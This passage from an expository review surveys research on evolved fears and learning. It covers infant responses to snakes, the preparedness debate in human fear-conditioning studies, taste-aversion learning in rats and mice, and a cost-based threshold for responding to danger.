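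Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, looked for a bodily response instead. They measured the pupils of six-month-olds, which widen with arousal, and matched the pictures in colour, brightness and size:

| Babies tested | Comparison | Average widening of the pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Spiders and flowers | 0.14 mm and 0.03 mm |
| The same 16 | Snakes and fish | 0.16 mm for both |
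| 32 others, each seeing one kind of animal | Snakes and fish | 0.29 mm and 0.17 mm |

The researchers tested the additional babies in case seeing snakes had affected the first group's response to fish. The new difference was barely statistically significant, and the original result might mean that babies respond to animals in general. In *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, a commentary on the study, Denzer (2018) disputes both the evolutionary argument and the link between wide pupils and fear. Hoehl and colleagues themselves cite a study in which seven-month-olds' pupils widened more at happy faces than at fearful ones.

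Other measurements suggest that snakes attract babies' attention. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which babies aged 6 to 9 months watched films of snakes or elephants. Fear normally strengthens the startle response, but the babies' response was weaker during the snake films, especially when they heard a fearful voice. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* reports that pictures of snakes produced larger brain responses than pictures of frogs or caterpillars in babies aged 7 to 10 months, and interprets this as increased attention.

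In a 2019 review, LoBue and Karen Adolph argued that researchers had mistaken such responses for fear. Their reading fits the evidence better, since none of these experiments shows babies trying to avoid a snake. Attention could still help a child learn, because a child already looking at a snake when an adult screams can more easily connect the two.

### People who handle snakes

Watching a calm companion can also protect a monkey from learning to fear snakes. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which monkeys first watched another monkey behave calmly with snakes. When they later saw a frightened monkey, they acquired less fear than usual or none. Coelho, Polák and colleagues (2021) report in *Fear inoculation among snake experts* that exposure to snakes without a calm companion did not give the same protection.

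Coelho and colleagues also gave a 12-point questionnaire on fear of snakes to three groups of people in Thailand:

| Group | Number of people | Average fear score | Share above the cut-off for a possible phobia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake experts | 14 | 0.36 | 0% |
| Firefighters who remove snakes from houses | 28 | 3.15 | 7% |
| Students | 71 | 4.37 | 22% |

People who had been bitten by a snake averaged 0.63, compared with 4.17 for everyone else. Low fear may have led them to handle snakes and get bitten, since people who are afraid of snakes rarely choose to handle them. The groups also differed in age and sex, so the comparison doesn't show that bites reduce fear. A study of Igbo people in Nigeria found that those who met snakes more often feared them less, but that those who had been bitten were more likely to kill snakes.

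The monkey experiment is stronger evidence that experience can reduce the fear, because the researchers controlled what each animal saw. It also limits how rigid an inherited fear system can be. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) proposed that mammals have a "fear module" that reacts automatically to ancestral dangers and is largely unaffected by conscious thought. Watching a calm companion could still change how such a module responds, even if telling a frightened person that a snake is harmless did little to reduce the fear.

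## Conditioning experiments on prepared fear in people

In *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971, reprinted 2016), Seligman described how phobias differ from fears conditioned in the laboratory. Phobias often begin after a single event and resist extinction, whereas laboratory fears fade quickly once the shocks stop. Phobias also concern a limited set of objects, although learning theorists thought that people could learn to fear almost anything. People with phobias often know that the thing they fear is harmless, but this does little to calm them. Seligman concluded that phobias are cases of highly prepared learning, at one end of his continuum of preparedness.

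The limited set of objects bears more directly on evolution than the rest of his argument. Ohman and Mineka describe three studies in which raters judged how dangerous the object of each patient's phobia would have been before modern technology, from 1 (probably never dangerous) to 5 (probably dangerous in most circumstances). Most of the phobias of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland scored 4 or 5. But raters can easily think of an ancestral danger to fit a familiar phobia, so the scores are weak evidence.

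The uneven distribution could also arise without an inherited bias. Someone who has ridden in cars a thousand times without harm has a lot of evidence that cars are usually safe, so one accident may not produce a lasting fear. Most people have no such history with snakes. Psychologists call this effect of earlier harmless encounters latent inhibition. Researchers need to control what people learn about each object to separate latent inhibition from preparedness.

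### The fear module

Ohman and Mineka claim that their fear module has four properties. It is selective, so it responds most readily to cues that accompanied danger in the evolutionary past and links those cues with harm most easily. It is automatic, so a snake can set it off before the person is aware of seeing one. It is encapsulated, so conscious thought has little influence on it once it is active. It also has its own neural circuit, which is centred on the amygdala and older than the parts of the brain that handle language.

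None of these properties proves that the module evolved to deal with ancestral dangers. Long practice, for example, can also make a response automatic. Ohman and Mineka therefore treat the properties like signs in a medical diagnosis, more convincing together than separately. Conditioning experiments mainly test whether human fear learning is selective and encapsulated.

### Snakes, flowers and mild shocks

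In the standard experiment, a volunteer looks at pictures while electrodes measure the skin's electrical conductance, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. One group sees a snake and a spider, and another sees a flower and a mushroom. For each person, a shock follows one of the two pictures but never the other. Each volunteer sets the shock to a level that is uncomfortable but not painful. After several pairings, the experimenter stops the shocks but keeps showing both pictures.

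Each group needs two pictures because shocks can make people respond more strongly to anything unpleasant, even if they have not connected it with the shock. If a shock has followed the snake picture, this general jumpiness should also raise the response to the spider picture, so the difference between the two responses reflects what the person has learned about the snake. If people are prepared to fear snakes and spiders, this difference should last longer after the shocks stop than the equivalent difference between a flower and a mushroom.

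In *The premise of equipotentiality in human classical conditioning* (1976), Arne Ohman and his colleagues found that responses to snakes or spiders lasted longer after the shocks stopped than responses to flowers or mushrooms, with responses to circles or triangles in between. The groups learned equally fast while the shocks continued, and Ohman and Mineka suggest that everyone learned too quickly for a difference to show. In an earlier experiment by Ohman's group, a single shock after a picture of a snake was enough to produce a lasting response, while five shocks after a picture of a house were not.

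Ohman's group tested whether people learn more about snakes than flowers simply because snakes attract more attention. If so, the difference should appear whatever follows them. The group replaced the shock with a signal to which volunteers had to react quickly. The advantage of snakes and spiders disappeared, and in a later experiment responses to flowers and mushrooms lasted longer. This resembles the selectivity Garcia found in rats. But the volunteers in the later experiment had shown little sign of learning during training with the signal, so other psychologists doubted whether the comparison was fair.

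Edwin Cook and colleagues reported in 1986 that the kind of unpleasant event matters too. Responses to pictures of snakes and spiders outlasted responses to neutral pictures when the event was a loud noise with a vibration, and especially when it was a shock, but not when it was the noise alone. People may therefore connect snakes with something that hurts the skin rather than with unpleasant events in general. Volunteers' hearts sped up at pictures of snakes and spiders that signalled a shock or noise, but slowed down at neutral pictures that signalled the same events. As with babies on the visual cliff, a faster heartbeat suggests defence and a slower one interest.

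### Counting the results

In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 such experiments from 23 studies, with 1,887 participants. Responses to snakes and spiders resisted extinction significantly more than responses to neutral cues in 10 of the 32 experiments. Åhs and colleagues concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of specific phobias. They suspected that the early successes were partly due to publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish mainly positive results.

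Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, objected that this method ignores statistical power, the probability that a study will produce a significant result if the effect is real. Suppose preparedness is real and 26 studies each have a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. About nine will detect it and 17 will miss it, so someone who counts the results will wrongly conclude that most of the evidence is against preparedness.

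Del Giudice also corrected the count. The review's table combined six experiments by Cook and colleagues into one test, which left 27 tests. One had never tested the difference in question. Another, which the review had counted as a failure, found greater resistance to extinction, but only after brief retraining. This left 11 significant results out of 26. If there were no effect, only one or two would be significant by chance. To obtain 11 by chance, researchers would have had to run about 220 tests and leave nearly 200 of them unpublished.

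Researchers can also obtain a significant result by trying several analyses and reporting only the one that produces it. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect, is below 0.05. Del Giudice checked for selective reporting with a p-curve, the distribution of significant p-values in a set of studies. If there were no effect, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 would be as common as those between 0 and 0.01. Real effects produce more very small values. Of the 11 significant values, six were below 0.01 and only two were above 0.04, so selective reporting probably cannot explain all the positive results.

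It may still have exaggerated the effect. All eight usable tests from 1975 to 1981 came from Ohman and his collaborators, and all were significant. Only three of the 18 published later were significant, slightly more than the one that chance would typically produce. Del Giudice estimated that the type of picture accounted for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in extinction that remained after allowing for other factors, or 1.2 per cent without the studies by Ohman's group.

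An effect that small requires a large study. How large depends on how closely a person's responses to the two pictures correlate, which the original papers did not report. Del Giudice therefore calculated the requirements for three possible correlations:

| Correlation between responses to the two pictures | Participants needed for 80% power | Power of a typical study, with 54 participants |
|---|---|---|
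| 0.30 | 230 | about 27% |
| 0.50 | 164 | about 36% |
| 0.70 | 100 | about 54% |

The combined experiments by Cook and colleagues found no significant effect in 292 participants, and no other study had more than 230. Their result counts against preparedness, although some of their experiments used a loud noise, which seems less effective than a shock. Del Giudice considers the evidence tentatively favourable but far from conclusive, and thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias. He recommends large studies with preregistered analyses.

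### Expecting the worst

Even a reliable effect would not show that people inherit it, because adults have heard about dangerous snakes all their lives and may expect something bad to follow a picture of one. Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, argued that this expectancy bias can produce the results that others attribute to preparedness. A volunteer who already expects a shock after a snake picture will readily connect the two, and will take longer to believe that the shocks have stopped. In Davey's account, the expectation depends on how dangerous the object seems, how well it fits the unpleasant event, and how much the person already fears it. Culture and personal experience influence all of these.

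Andrew Tomarken, Mineka and Michael Cook had measured such biases in 1989 by asking people how often shocks followed different pictures. Volunteers saw 72 pictures of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each picture, and the three outcomes were equally likely after every kind of picture. People who were afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often a shock had followed the animal they feared. They were fairly accurate about the other combinations and about the total number of shocks. The bias was weaker in people with little fear of these animals.

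The tone might have been less memorable than the shock, so the researchers replaced it with a chime and flashing lights, which volunteers rated as equally noticeable. Frightened people still overestimated only the shocks. Fear can therefore distort a person's memory of what followed a snake, but the fear itself could be inherited, learned or both. This distortion could also keep a phobia going by making harmless encounters seem more dangerous than they were.

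In later experiments, volunteers stated their expectations before seeing any pictures and estimated the number of shocks afterwards. According to Ohman and Mineka, people initially expected shocks after both ancient dangers, such as snakes, and modern ones, such as damaged electrical outlets. By the end, they overestimated only the shocks that had followed the ancient dangers. Even people who were very afraid of damaged outlets had corrected their expectations about them. This is hard to explain with Davey's account, because volunteers had initially expected shocks after outlets too, and in a separate test people judged that damaged outlets fitted better with shocks than snakes did.

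An accidental finding supports Davey's account. Students did not normally overestimate how often shocks followed a picture of a man with a knife, but they did after a rapist had threatened women with a knife on campus, and after news of a fatal stabbing. Alarming news can therefore produce the same bias for a modern weapon within days or weeks. In *The expectancy bias model of selective associations*, Davey and Dixon (1996) also found that the same judgements of danger, fit and prior fear predicted people's expectations about both ancient and modern threats.

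The two theories are hard to test against each other. *What is the critical evidence favoring expectancy bias theory* (1995), a commentary on Davey's article, criticizes him for not specifying what evidence would support his theory and refute preparedness. Davey accepts that expectancy biases and evolved predispositions may coexist. Ohman and Mineka are similarly flexible, allowing that guns might activate the fear module if a culture associates them strongly enough with danger.

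### Guns and electrical outlets

Conditioning experiments with modern dangers such as guns test more clearly whether a cultural reputation for danger explains why conditioned responses to snakes persist. If those responses outlast responses to guns that people consider equally dangerous, reputation cannot fully explain the difference. If both last equally long, culture can produce such persistence, although responses to snakes might still persist for a different reason.

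Ohman and Mineka review three such experiments. In 1981 Kenneth Hugdahl and Anne-Christine Kärker found that conditioned responses to snakes and spiders outlasted those to electrical outlets and geometric shapes. But the study had only 45 volunteers, and they had presumably used outlets safely for years, so latent inhibition could explain why their fear of outlets faded. Cook and colleagues found that responses to snakes outlasted those to guns when both were paired with a loud noise, even though a loud noise fits a gun better than a snake. However, the same experiment found no significant difference between snakes and household objects, which weakens the finding.

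Hugdahl and Bjørn Helge Johnsen obtained a different result in 1989. They showed volunteers snakes and guns that pointed either at them or to one side. Responses to a gun pointed at the volunteer and followed by a loud noise were as persistent as those to a snake pointed at the volunteer and followed by a shock. Davey took this as evidence that modern dangers can condition fear as well as ancient ones. Ohman and Mineka reply that volunteers had reacted strongly to the gun pointed at them from the start. Even when the noise followed only the gun pointed to the side, volunteers responded more to the gun pointed at them. The noise may therefore have strengthened an existing alarm rather than taught people to associate the gun with noise.

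Twin studies offer little help with this question. Ohman and Mineka cite evidence that genes and individual experience both contribute to animal phobias, but twin studies measure the causes of differences between people. If everyone inherited the same bias about snakes, a twin study could not detect it, because it would cause no differences. Also, genes that make some people more anxious in general could increase their fear of snakes even if every specific fear were learned.

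### Telling people that the shocks are over

Another kind of experiment, called instructed extinction, tests whether the fear module is immune to conscious thought. After the training, the experimenter tells the volunteers that there will be no more shocks, and often removes the shock electrode. If prepared fears are encapsulated in this way, the message should abolish the response to a flower but not to a snake.

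*Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) reports that most early experiments fitted this prediction. In 1977 Hugdahl and Ohman found that the message eliminated an early component of the skin response to circles and triangles but not to snakes and spiders. In 1978 Hugdahl gave some volunteers no shocks and only warned them that one might follow a snake or spider. Their responses persisted even after he told them that the danger was over. Joaquim Soares and Ohman found in 1993 that responses to snakes and spiders survived the message, though they were weaker, even when another image quickly followed and masked each picture. Cook and colleagues, however, found that the message worked on fear of snakes and spiders too.

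In these studies, one group usually saw snakes and spiders and another saw neutral pictures. People who see only snakes and spiders may become more anxious overall, which could make any conditioned response harder to remove. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, therefore compared each person's responses to different kinds of picture. In their first experiment, the message removed the conditioned response to pointed guns. The second gave some inconclusive evidence that responses to snakes and spiders survived the message. The third compared the two kinds of danger directly, and the message reduced responses to snakes, spiders and guns by similar amounts.

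Luck and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence against encapsulation and for a cultural explanation. The result does count against encapsulation, at least for responses of this kind. It also undermines an argument in *Slithering snakes, angry men and out-group members* (Mallan, Lipp and Cochrane, 2013), which distinguished fear of animals from fear of angry or foreign-looking faces partly on the grounds that conscious thought could change only the fear of faces.

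But the evidence for a cultural origin is weaker. People could inherit a readiness to fear snakes and still calm down when they receive reliable information. Someone who knows that the electrode is gone has almost conclusive evidence that no shock will come, but has learned nothing about whether snakes bite. An inherited estimate of the danger of real snakes could stay the same while the skin response disappeared. Luck and Lipp report a similar separation for neutral pictures. Volunteers who heard that the shocks were over no longer sweated more at the picture that had preceded the shocks than at the other picture, but they still rated it as less pleasant.

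### Mild shocks and deadly snakes

Laboratory conditions differ greatly from those in which natural selection could have shaped a fear of snakes. An animal that ignored a venomous snake might die, while a volunteer who ignores a picture of one receives a tolerable shock that he or she agreed to. The volunteer also cannot run away or decide how close to go. The experiment measures only how long a slight increase in sweating lasts.

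Sweating is also a poor measure of fear. Ohman and Mineka acknowledge that skin conductance reflects attention, interest and general arousal as well. Luck and Lipp cite evidence that it follows the same pattern whether or not the expected event is unpleasant. Someone could show a lasting skin response to a snake without being afraid of it, and someone with a strong inherited fear might show little response in an obviously safe room. The experiments therefore cannot measure how strongly people would react to a real snake.

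However, preparedness theory predicts that people need very little evidence to learn a prepared fear. Even a mild shock should therefore make people much more afraid of snakes than of flowers, but the effect in Del Giudice's analysis is smaller than this predicts. Ohman and Mineka note that nobody seems to have investigated whether a mildly unpleasant event can produce a fear as strong as a phobia when the cue is an ancestral danger. Ethical limits make this hard to study in people, which is one reason Ohman and Mineka rely so heavily on studies of monkeys that learned to fear snakes from edited films.

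The strength of the shock may also explain some of the differences Seligman noticed between phobias and laboratory fears. In the 1960s Wagner Bridger and Irwin Mandel used shocks that all their volunteers found very painful, and about 10 per cent refused to continue. Luck and Lipp report that responses to neutral cues persisted even after the researchers said the shocks were over. A severe experience can therefore make a fear resist reassurance, even if the cue never threatened anyone's ancestors.

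## Taste aversion: learning from one illness hours later

Volunteers in fear-conditioning experiments receive only mild shocks, but rats in taste-aversion experiments become ill, much as they would after eating a natural poison. A rat that becomes ill just once after drinking sweetened water may avoid the taste for more than a month.

Researchers first studied such aversions for military reasons. During the Second World War, British scientists tested poisoned baits for killing rats and mice in foxholes and on beaches. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015) describes how the animals often ate only a little, fell ill, recovered and then refused the bait. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* reports that the animals readily ate the same poison in a different food, so they had learned to avoid the food rather than the poison.

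In the early 1950s John Garcia was studying the effects of radiation at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco. He noticed that irradiated rats avoided water from plastic bottles but still drank from glass ones. He suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste that the rats connected with radiation sickness. When he gave rats saccharin-flavoured water while they were being irradiated, they later avoided saccharin. They seldom avoided the compartment where the radiation had made them ill.

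### Garcia and Koelling's experiment

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether rats connect some cues more easily with illness and others more easily with pain. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered flavoured water, and their licks also set off a flashing light and a clicking noise. Some rats then became ill, while others received an electric shock. After several sessions, the researchers separated the cues by offering the flavoured water without light or noise, and plain water with both.

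| Cue | After illness | After shock |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Strong aversion | Little or no aversion |
| Light and noise | Little or no aversion | Strong aversion |

Differences in how noticeable the cues were, or in how bad illness and shock were, don't explain why the pattern reversed. If tastes were simply easier to notice than lights and noises, rats should have avoided the taste after shock as well. If illness were simply worse than shock, it should have produced the stronger aversion to both cues. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, adds that the result is as relevant to fear as to poison, because it shows that rats connect pain selectively with sights and sounds.

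Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper. Some referees thought it used too many treatments and others too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Illness made rats avoid the taste but not the size, and shock made them avoid the size but not the taste.

### Missing controls

The original experiment had no control groups. Illness might make a rat temporarily warier of any taste, and shock might make it warier of any light or noise, even if the rat had not learned to associate them. In 1981 Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They drank less of a new saccharin solution 35 minutes after an injection of lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea, but not six hours after.

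Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these brief effects could not explain. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either lithium, which causes illness, or a shock. The next day it received the other unpleasant event without the cue, so all the trained rats had experienced both. Four days later, after only one pairing, the rats almost completely avoided the light if a shock had followed it and the taste if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with shock.

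Rats probably inherit the bias toward linking tastes with illness, because they show it at one day old, when they have had little time to learn which events go together. Domjan and his colleagues tested pups, first at five days old and then at one day old, because adult rats might have learned from their own meals that tastes often precede stomach trouble and lights do not. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of a cardboard surface instead of a light. Illness made the pups avoid saccharin but not the cardboard, and shock made them avoid the cardboard but not saccharin.

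The learned reactions also differ. Miller found that rats froze when they heard a noise that had preceded a shock, but gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when they tasted something that had preceded illness. These reactions to the taste look more like disgust than fear.

### Illness that begins hours later

Poisons often take time to act, so an animal must be able to connect an illness with something it ate much earlier. In 1966, Garcia and his colleagues found that rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the injection that made them ill came 75 minutes after they drank it. In most other kinds of learning, animals don't associate events more than about a minute apart (Kwok and Boakes, 2015, *Taste aversion learning despite long delays*).

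The delay can be much longer. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats avoided saccharin even when the spinning began nine hours after they drank it. The longest delay that still produces an aversion varies with the taste and the treatment. In *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, Kalat and Rozin (1973) report that rats poisoned six hours after drinking a sugar solution acquired no significant aversion to it.

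Sceptics suggested that an aftertaste lingered until the illness began, so the true delay was short. Kwok and Boakes consider a 1970 experiment the best evidence against this. Rats learned to avoid a drink because of its high or low temperature, even though the illness was delayed and the liquid must have reached body temperature soon after they swallowed it.

### How one illness can be enough

A Bayesian calculation shows how a single illness could justify a lasting aversion to a taste but not to a light. Nobody has measured the rates for wild rats, but suppose for illustration that a toxic food causes illness 80 per cent of the time and that an unrelated illness follows 1 per cent of meals. Illness is then 80 times as likely after a toxic food as after a safe one, so one illness multiplies the odds that the food is toxic by 80.

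Suppose also that a rat starts with a 10 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that any new taste belongs to a toxic food. One illness raises the odds to 80 to 9, a probability of about 90 per cent. If the rat starts with a 0.01 per cent probability that a light causes illness, the same evidence raises it to only 0.8 per cent.

Safe meals count as evidence too. A rat stays well after 99 per cent of safe meals but only 20 per cent of toxic ones, so each meal without illness divides the odds of toxicity by about five. Four such meals divide them by about 600:

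| Possible cause | Probability before the illness | Probability after one illness |
|---|---|---|
| New taste | 10% | 90% |
| Taste after one safe meal | 2.2% | 64% |
| Taste after four safe meals | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| Light | 0.01% | 0.8% |

On these figures, three illnesses that each followed the light alone would raise the probability that the light causes illness to about 98 per cent. Garcia and Koelling's rats still largely ignored the light and noise after several pairings with illness, but the light and noise had always come with the taste. If the taste already explains the illness, the illness is hardly any evidence that the light causes it.

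### Wariness of new foods

An animal can learn from an illness only if it survives. Rats are especially vulnerable to poison because they cannot vomit. They protect themselves by eating only a little of an unfamiliar food and then waiting. If ten grams of a bait would kill a rat and two grams would make it ill, a rat that eats two grams will survive and can learn to avoid the bait.

The rat needs both defences, because the first meal might kill it if it weren't wary, and it would make itself ill again and again if it didn't learn the aversion. Domjan found that illness also temporarily makes rats warier of new flavours, which would help an animal living near more than one source of poison.

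Novelty also affects which food a rat avoids after an illness. Kalat and Rozin cite experiments in which rats drank both a familiar and a new drink before being poisoned. The rats acquired a much stronger aversion to the new drink, even when they had drunk the familiar one more recently. This fits the calculation, because earlier safe meals are evidence that a food is safe.

However, rats can quickly learn an aversion to a new taste even if it doesn't make them hesitate. Kwok and Boakes point out that, from the start, rats readily drink the sweet solutions used in most of these experiments. Wariness limits how much of a new food a rat eats the first time, and aversion learning determines what it does the next time.

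### Learned safety

The longer the delay between the taste and the illness, the weaker the aversion. Kalat and Rozin proposed that a rat at first treats a new taste as possibly dangerous, and gradually learns that it is safe as the hours pass without harm. They called this learned safety, and offered it as an alternative to the obvious explanation that the rat's memory of the taste fades.

Rats remember a taste for much longer than a few hours. In one experiment, some rats drank a protein solution once, then drank it again three weeks later and were poisoned. They acquired a weaker aversion to it than rats that had never tasted it before the poisoning, and about the same aversion as rats that had first drunk it the previous day. Since their memory of the taste lasted three weeks, it cannot have disappeared after six hours.

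Kalat and Rozin then tested the two explanations against each other. Some rats drank a new solution half an hour before the poison, some four hours before, and others at both times. The rats that drank twice acquired a significantly weaker aversion than those that drank only half an hour before, and one similar to that of the rats that drank only four hours before. If fading memory were the problem, the second drink should have refreshed the memory and made their aversion at least as strong as that of the rats that drank only half an hour before. The result was the same in all four versions of the experiment, which used protein, sugar and salt solutions. For these rats, the time since they first tasted the solution mattered more than the time since they last tasted it.

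The illustrative calculation predicts that four safe meals should protect a taste far better than one, but Kalat and Rozin found no significant difference between one earlier exposure and three or seven. They had only about ten rats in each group, so they might have missed a difference. Rats might also treat a single safe meal as stronger evidence than the calculation assumes. If toxic food caused illness 99 per cent of the time, one safe meal would exactly cancel out one illness, and the probability that the food is toxic would return to 10 per cent.

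Learned safety may also wear off in less than three weeks. Kwok and Boakes let rats drink a sour solution on two successive days. Ten days later, the rats responded to it in a conditioning experiment as if it were completely new. The solutions and the measures of learning differed, so the results do not directly conflict.

### Could general rules of learning explain it?

Many psychologists doubted that taste aversion needed its own evolutionary explanation. *Classical Conditioning* supports their view by pointing out that everything known to affect ordinary associations also affects flavour aversions. For example, rats learn an aversion only if the flavour and the illness tend to occur together.

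In 1971 the psychologist Sam Revusky argued that rats can learn taste aversions over long delays because a rat may taste nothing else for hours after a drink, so nothing competes with the taste of that drink when illness comes. In a shock experiment, an animal sees and hears many things between the cue and the shock, and any of them may become connected with the shock instead. To test this, Revusky gave rats saccharin, then vinegar 15 minutes later, and made them ill an hour after that. The vinegar weakened their aversion to saccharin, and stronger vinegar weakened it more.

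Kwok and Boakes found similar interference in rats that drank sugar water and were injected with lithium 65 minutes later. A sour drink in between weakened the aversion to sugar, especially if it came late in the interval. Even moving the rats to an unfamiliar place immediately before the injection weakened the aversion.

Competition therefore affects what rats learn, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Kalat and Rozin had found that longer delays weaken an aversion even when rats taste nothing in between. A bias towards connecting tastes with illness is also not enough for rats to learn after a delay. One-day-old pups selectively connected tastes with illness when the injection came immediately, but learned nothing when it came 30 or 90 minutes later.

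Revusky's theory also assumes that rats connect illness more readily with tastes than with sights and sounds, as Garcia and Koelling discovered. Without this bias, everything a rat saw and heard during the delay would compete with the taste. The theory may explain how rats learn over long delays, but it doesn't explain the bias.

The disagreement is smaller if evolution adjusts general learning mechanisms instead of building new ones. Kalat and Rozin suggested that animals may learn in much the same way, only faster, that other cues are harmless. Lotem and Halpern similarly treat the rats' selectivity and tolerance of delay as settings of ordinary associative learning, and cite the flies that evolved a bias towards whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors. Such an inherited setting would still be a danger prior, even if rats used the same mechanisms to learn about food, shocks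 and illness.

### How the brain connects a flavour with a later illness

Whichever explanation is right, the brain has to link the flavour to an illness that starts after the meal. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) studied this process in mice in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and familiar to others from the previous four days. About 30 minutes later, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. When the mice were given a choice between the flavour and water two days afterwards, those that had first tasted it just before the illness strongly avoided it, while those that already knew it still preferred it to water.

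The researchers then mapped brain activity while the mice drank, while they were ill and when they tasted the flavour again. A network centred on the amygdala responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages. In the central amygdala, the main part of this network, 34 per cent of neurons responded to the new flavour and 11 per cent to water. In a separate experiment, 17 per cent responded to a familiar flavour.

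Recordings from individual cells showed that almost all of these neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so they could not have bridged the delay by staying active until the illness began. Half an hour after the mice drank, the researchers used light to stimulate CGRP neurons, brainstem cells that signal malaise. This reactivated the neurons that had responded to the new flavour but had little effect on those that had responded to water. Lithium did the same, unless the researchers had destroyed the CGRP neurons beforehand. Stimulating the CGRP neurons without lithium also produced an aversion to a new flavour, but not to a familiar one.

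Two days later, the response to the flavour had grown in the flavour-responsive neurons that the CGRP neurons had reactivated most strongly, and had changed little in the others. When mice drank the flavour repeatedly without becoming ill, the amygdala's response to it faded, which may be part of the physical basis of learned safety.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe the preferential reactivation of recent flavours as a built-in prior. It would lead the brain to treat these flavours as the most likely causes of an illness, without searching through everything else that happened in the meantime. They suggest that a new flavour sets off chemical changes in the neurons that respond to it, making them more sensitive to a later malaise signal. They measured one such change, which lasted tens of seconds, but not the longer-lasting effects that would be needed to span a half-hour delay.

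The experiments also did not test whether illness would reactivate one new flavour rather than another if a mouse had recently tasted both. They do not prove that the reactivation causes the aversion, because destroying the CGRP neurons also removes much of the malaise signal.

In a preprint published six months later, *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety*, Jarvie, Ravi and colleagues (2025) silenced the CGRP neurons only while mice drank a new sweet solution, not during the illness that followed. The mice drank a normal amount on the first day but did not develop the usual aversion, so the neurons must help to record the taste as well as signal the illness. Different cells seem to do each job, since lithium activated 43 per cent of CGRP neurons but only 4 per cent responded both to lithium and to drinking a liquid food.

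### Quail and vampire bats

If natural selection produced these biases, they should suit the way each species finds its food. In 1971 Hardy Wilcoxon and his colleagues gave rats and bobwhite quail sour, dark blue water and made them ill half an hour later. The rats then avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, but avoided blue water more strongly. This difference fits how the two species feed. Quail pick out seeds and insects by sight in daylight and swallow them without chewing, while rats feed mostly in the dark.

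Quail also see colours much better than rats, so the blue may simply have been more noticeable to them. Garcia and Koelling had dealt with this kind of problem by testing shock as well as illness. The quail experiment used only illness, so it cannot show whether quail connect colour with illness in particular or learn readily about colours whatever the consequence.

Vampire bats are a more striking exception. They feed only on the blood of living animals, so they rarely risk eating something toxic. They can also starve within about three days without a meal, so refusing blood after an unrelated illness would be dangerous. In 2003 John Ratcliffe, Brock Fenton and Bennett Galef gave common vampire bats and three other bat species a new flavour and then made them ill. The other three species, which have more varied diets, learned to avoid the flavour, but the vampire bats did not.

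This is what we would expect if selection maintains taste aversion only where it is useful. But the vampire bat is a single example, and it differs from the other species in more than its diet. The evidence would be stronger if other animals that evolved a narrow, safe diet had independently lost the ability. The ability is widespread among animals without such diets, and *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* reviews it even in snails.

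### Avoiding the wrong food

A bias towards blaming recent tastes for illness helps only if food is usually the cause. Chemotherapy can cause severe nausea regardless of what the patient has eaten, and in the late 1970s the psychologist Ilene Bernstein noticed that children often came to dislike foods they had eaten around the time of treatment. She gave some children an unusually flavoured ice cream just before their chemotherapy. They later ate less of it than children who had received no chemotherapy, or who had received it without eating the ice cream first.

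Bernstein and her colleagues also found a use for the bias. Children who ate a new food before treatment tended to develop the aversion to that food instead of to their normal diet. American Scientist calls the new food a "dietary scapegoat". The method works for the same reason that rats avoid a new drink rather than a familiar one.

Knowing the true cause of an illness does not reliably prevent an aversion to the wrong food, as Seligman's lasting dislike of sauce béarnaise showed. People who then avoid the food don't get the chance to learn that it is harmless.

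The bias fails in the opposite direction when a poison acts too slowly. Warfarin, which kills rats by preventing their blood from clotting, produces no symptoms for several days. By then a rat has usually eaten the bait many times without feeling ill, so it has learned to treat the bait as safe.

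## How cautious an inherited prior should be

A rat that refuses a harmless food after an unrelated illness loses a few meals to a false alarm, a response to a danger that is absent. A miss, the failure to respond to a danger that is present, can be much worse, as when a rat keeps eating a slow poison and dies. An animal that cannot perfectly tell danger from safety can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms. How many it should accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

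### The response threshold

Suppose that an impala hears a rustle behind a bush. Running away costs it 1 unit of energy, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion and 1,000 units if there is. If the probability of a lion is *p*, staying costs 1,000 × *p* on average, so running is cheaper whenever 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1. In general:

respond when the probability of danger > cost of responding ÷ harm avoided

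The impala's threshold is therefore 0.1 per cent. When a rustle just reaches this threshold, 999 of every 1,000 escapes will be false alarms. The share of false alarms is lower across all its escapes, because some noises are much more likely to come from a lion. If running saved the impala only half the time, the harm avoided would average 500 units and the threshold would double to 0.2 per cent.

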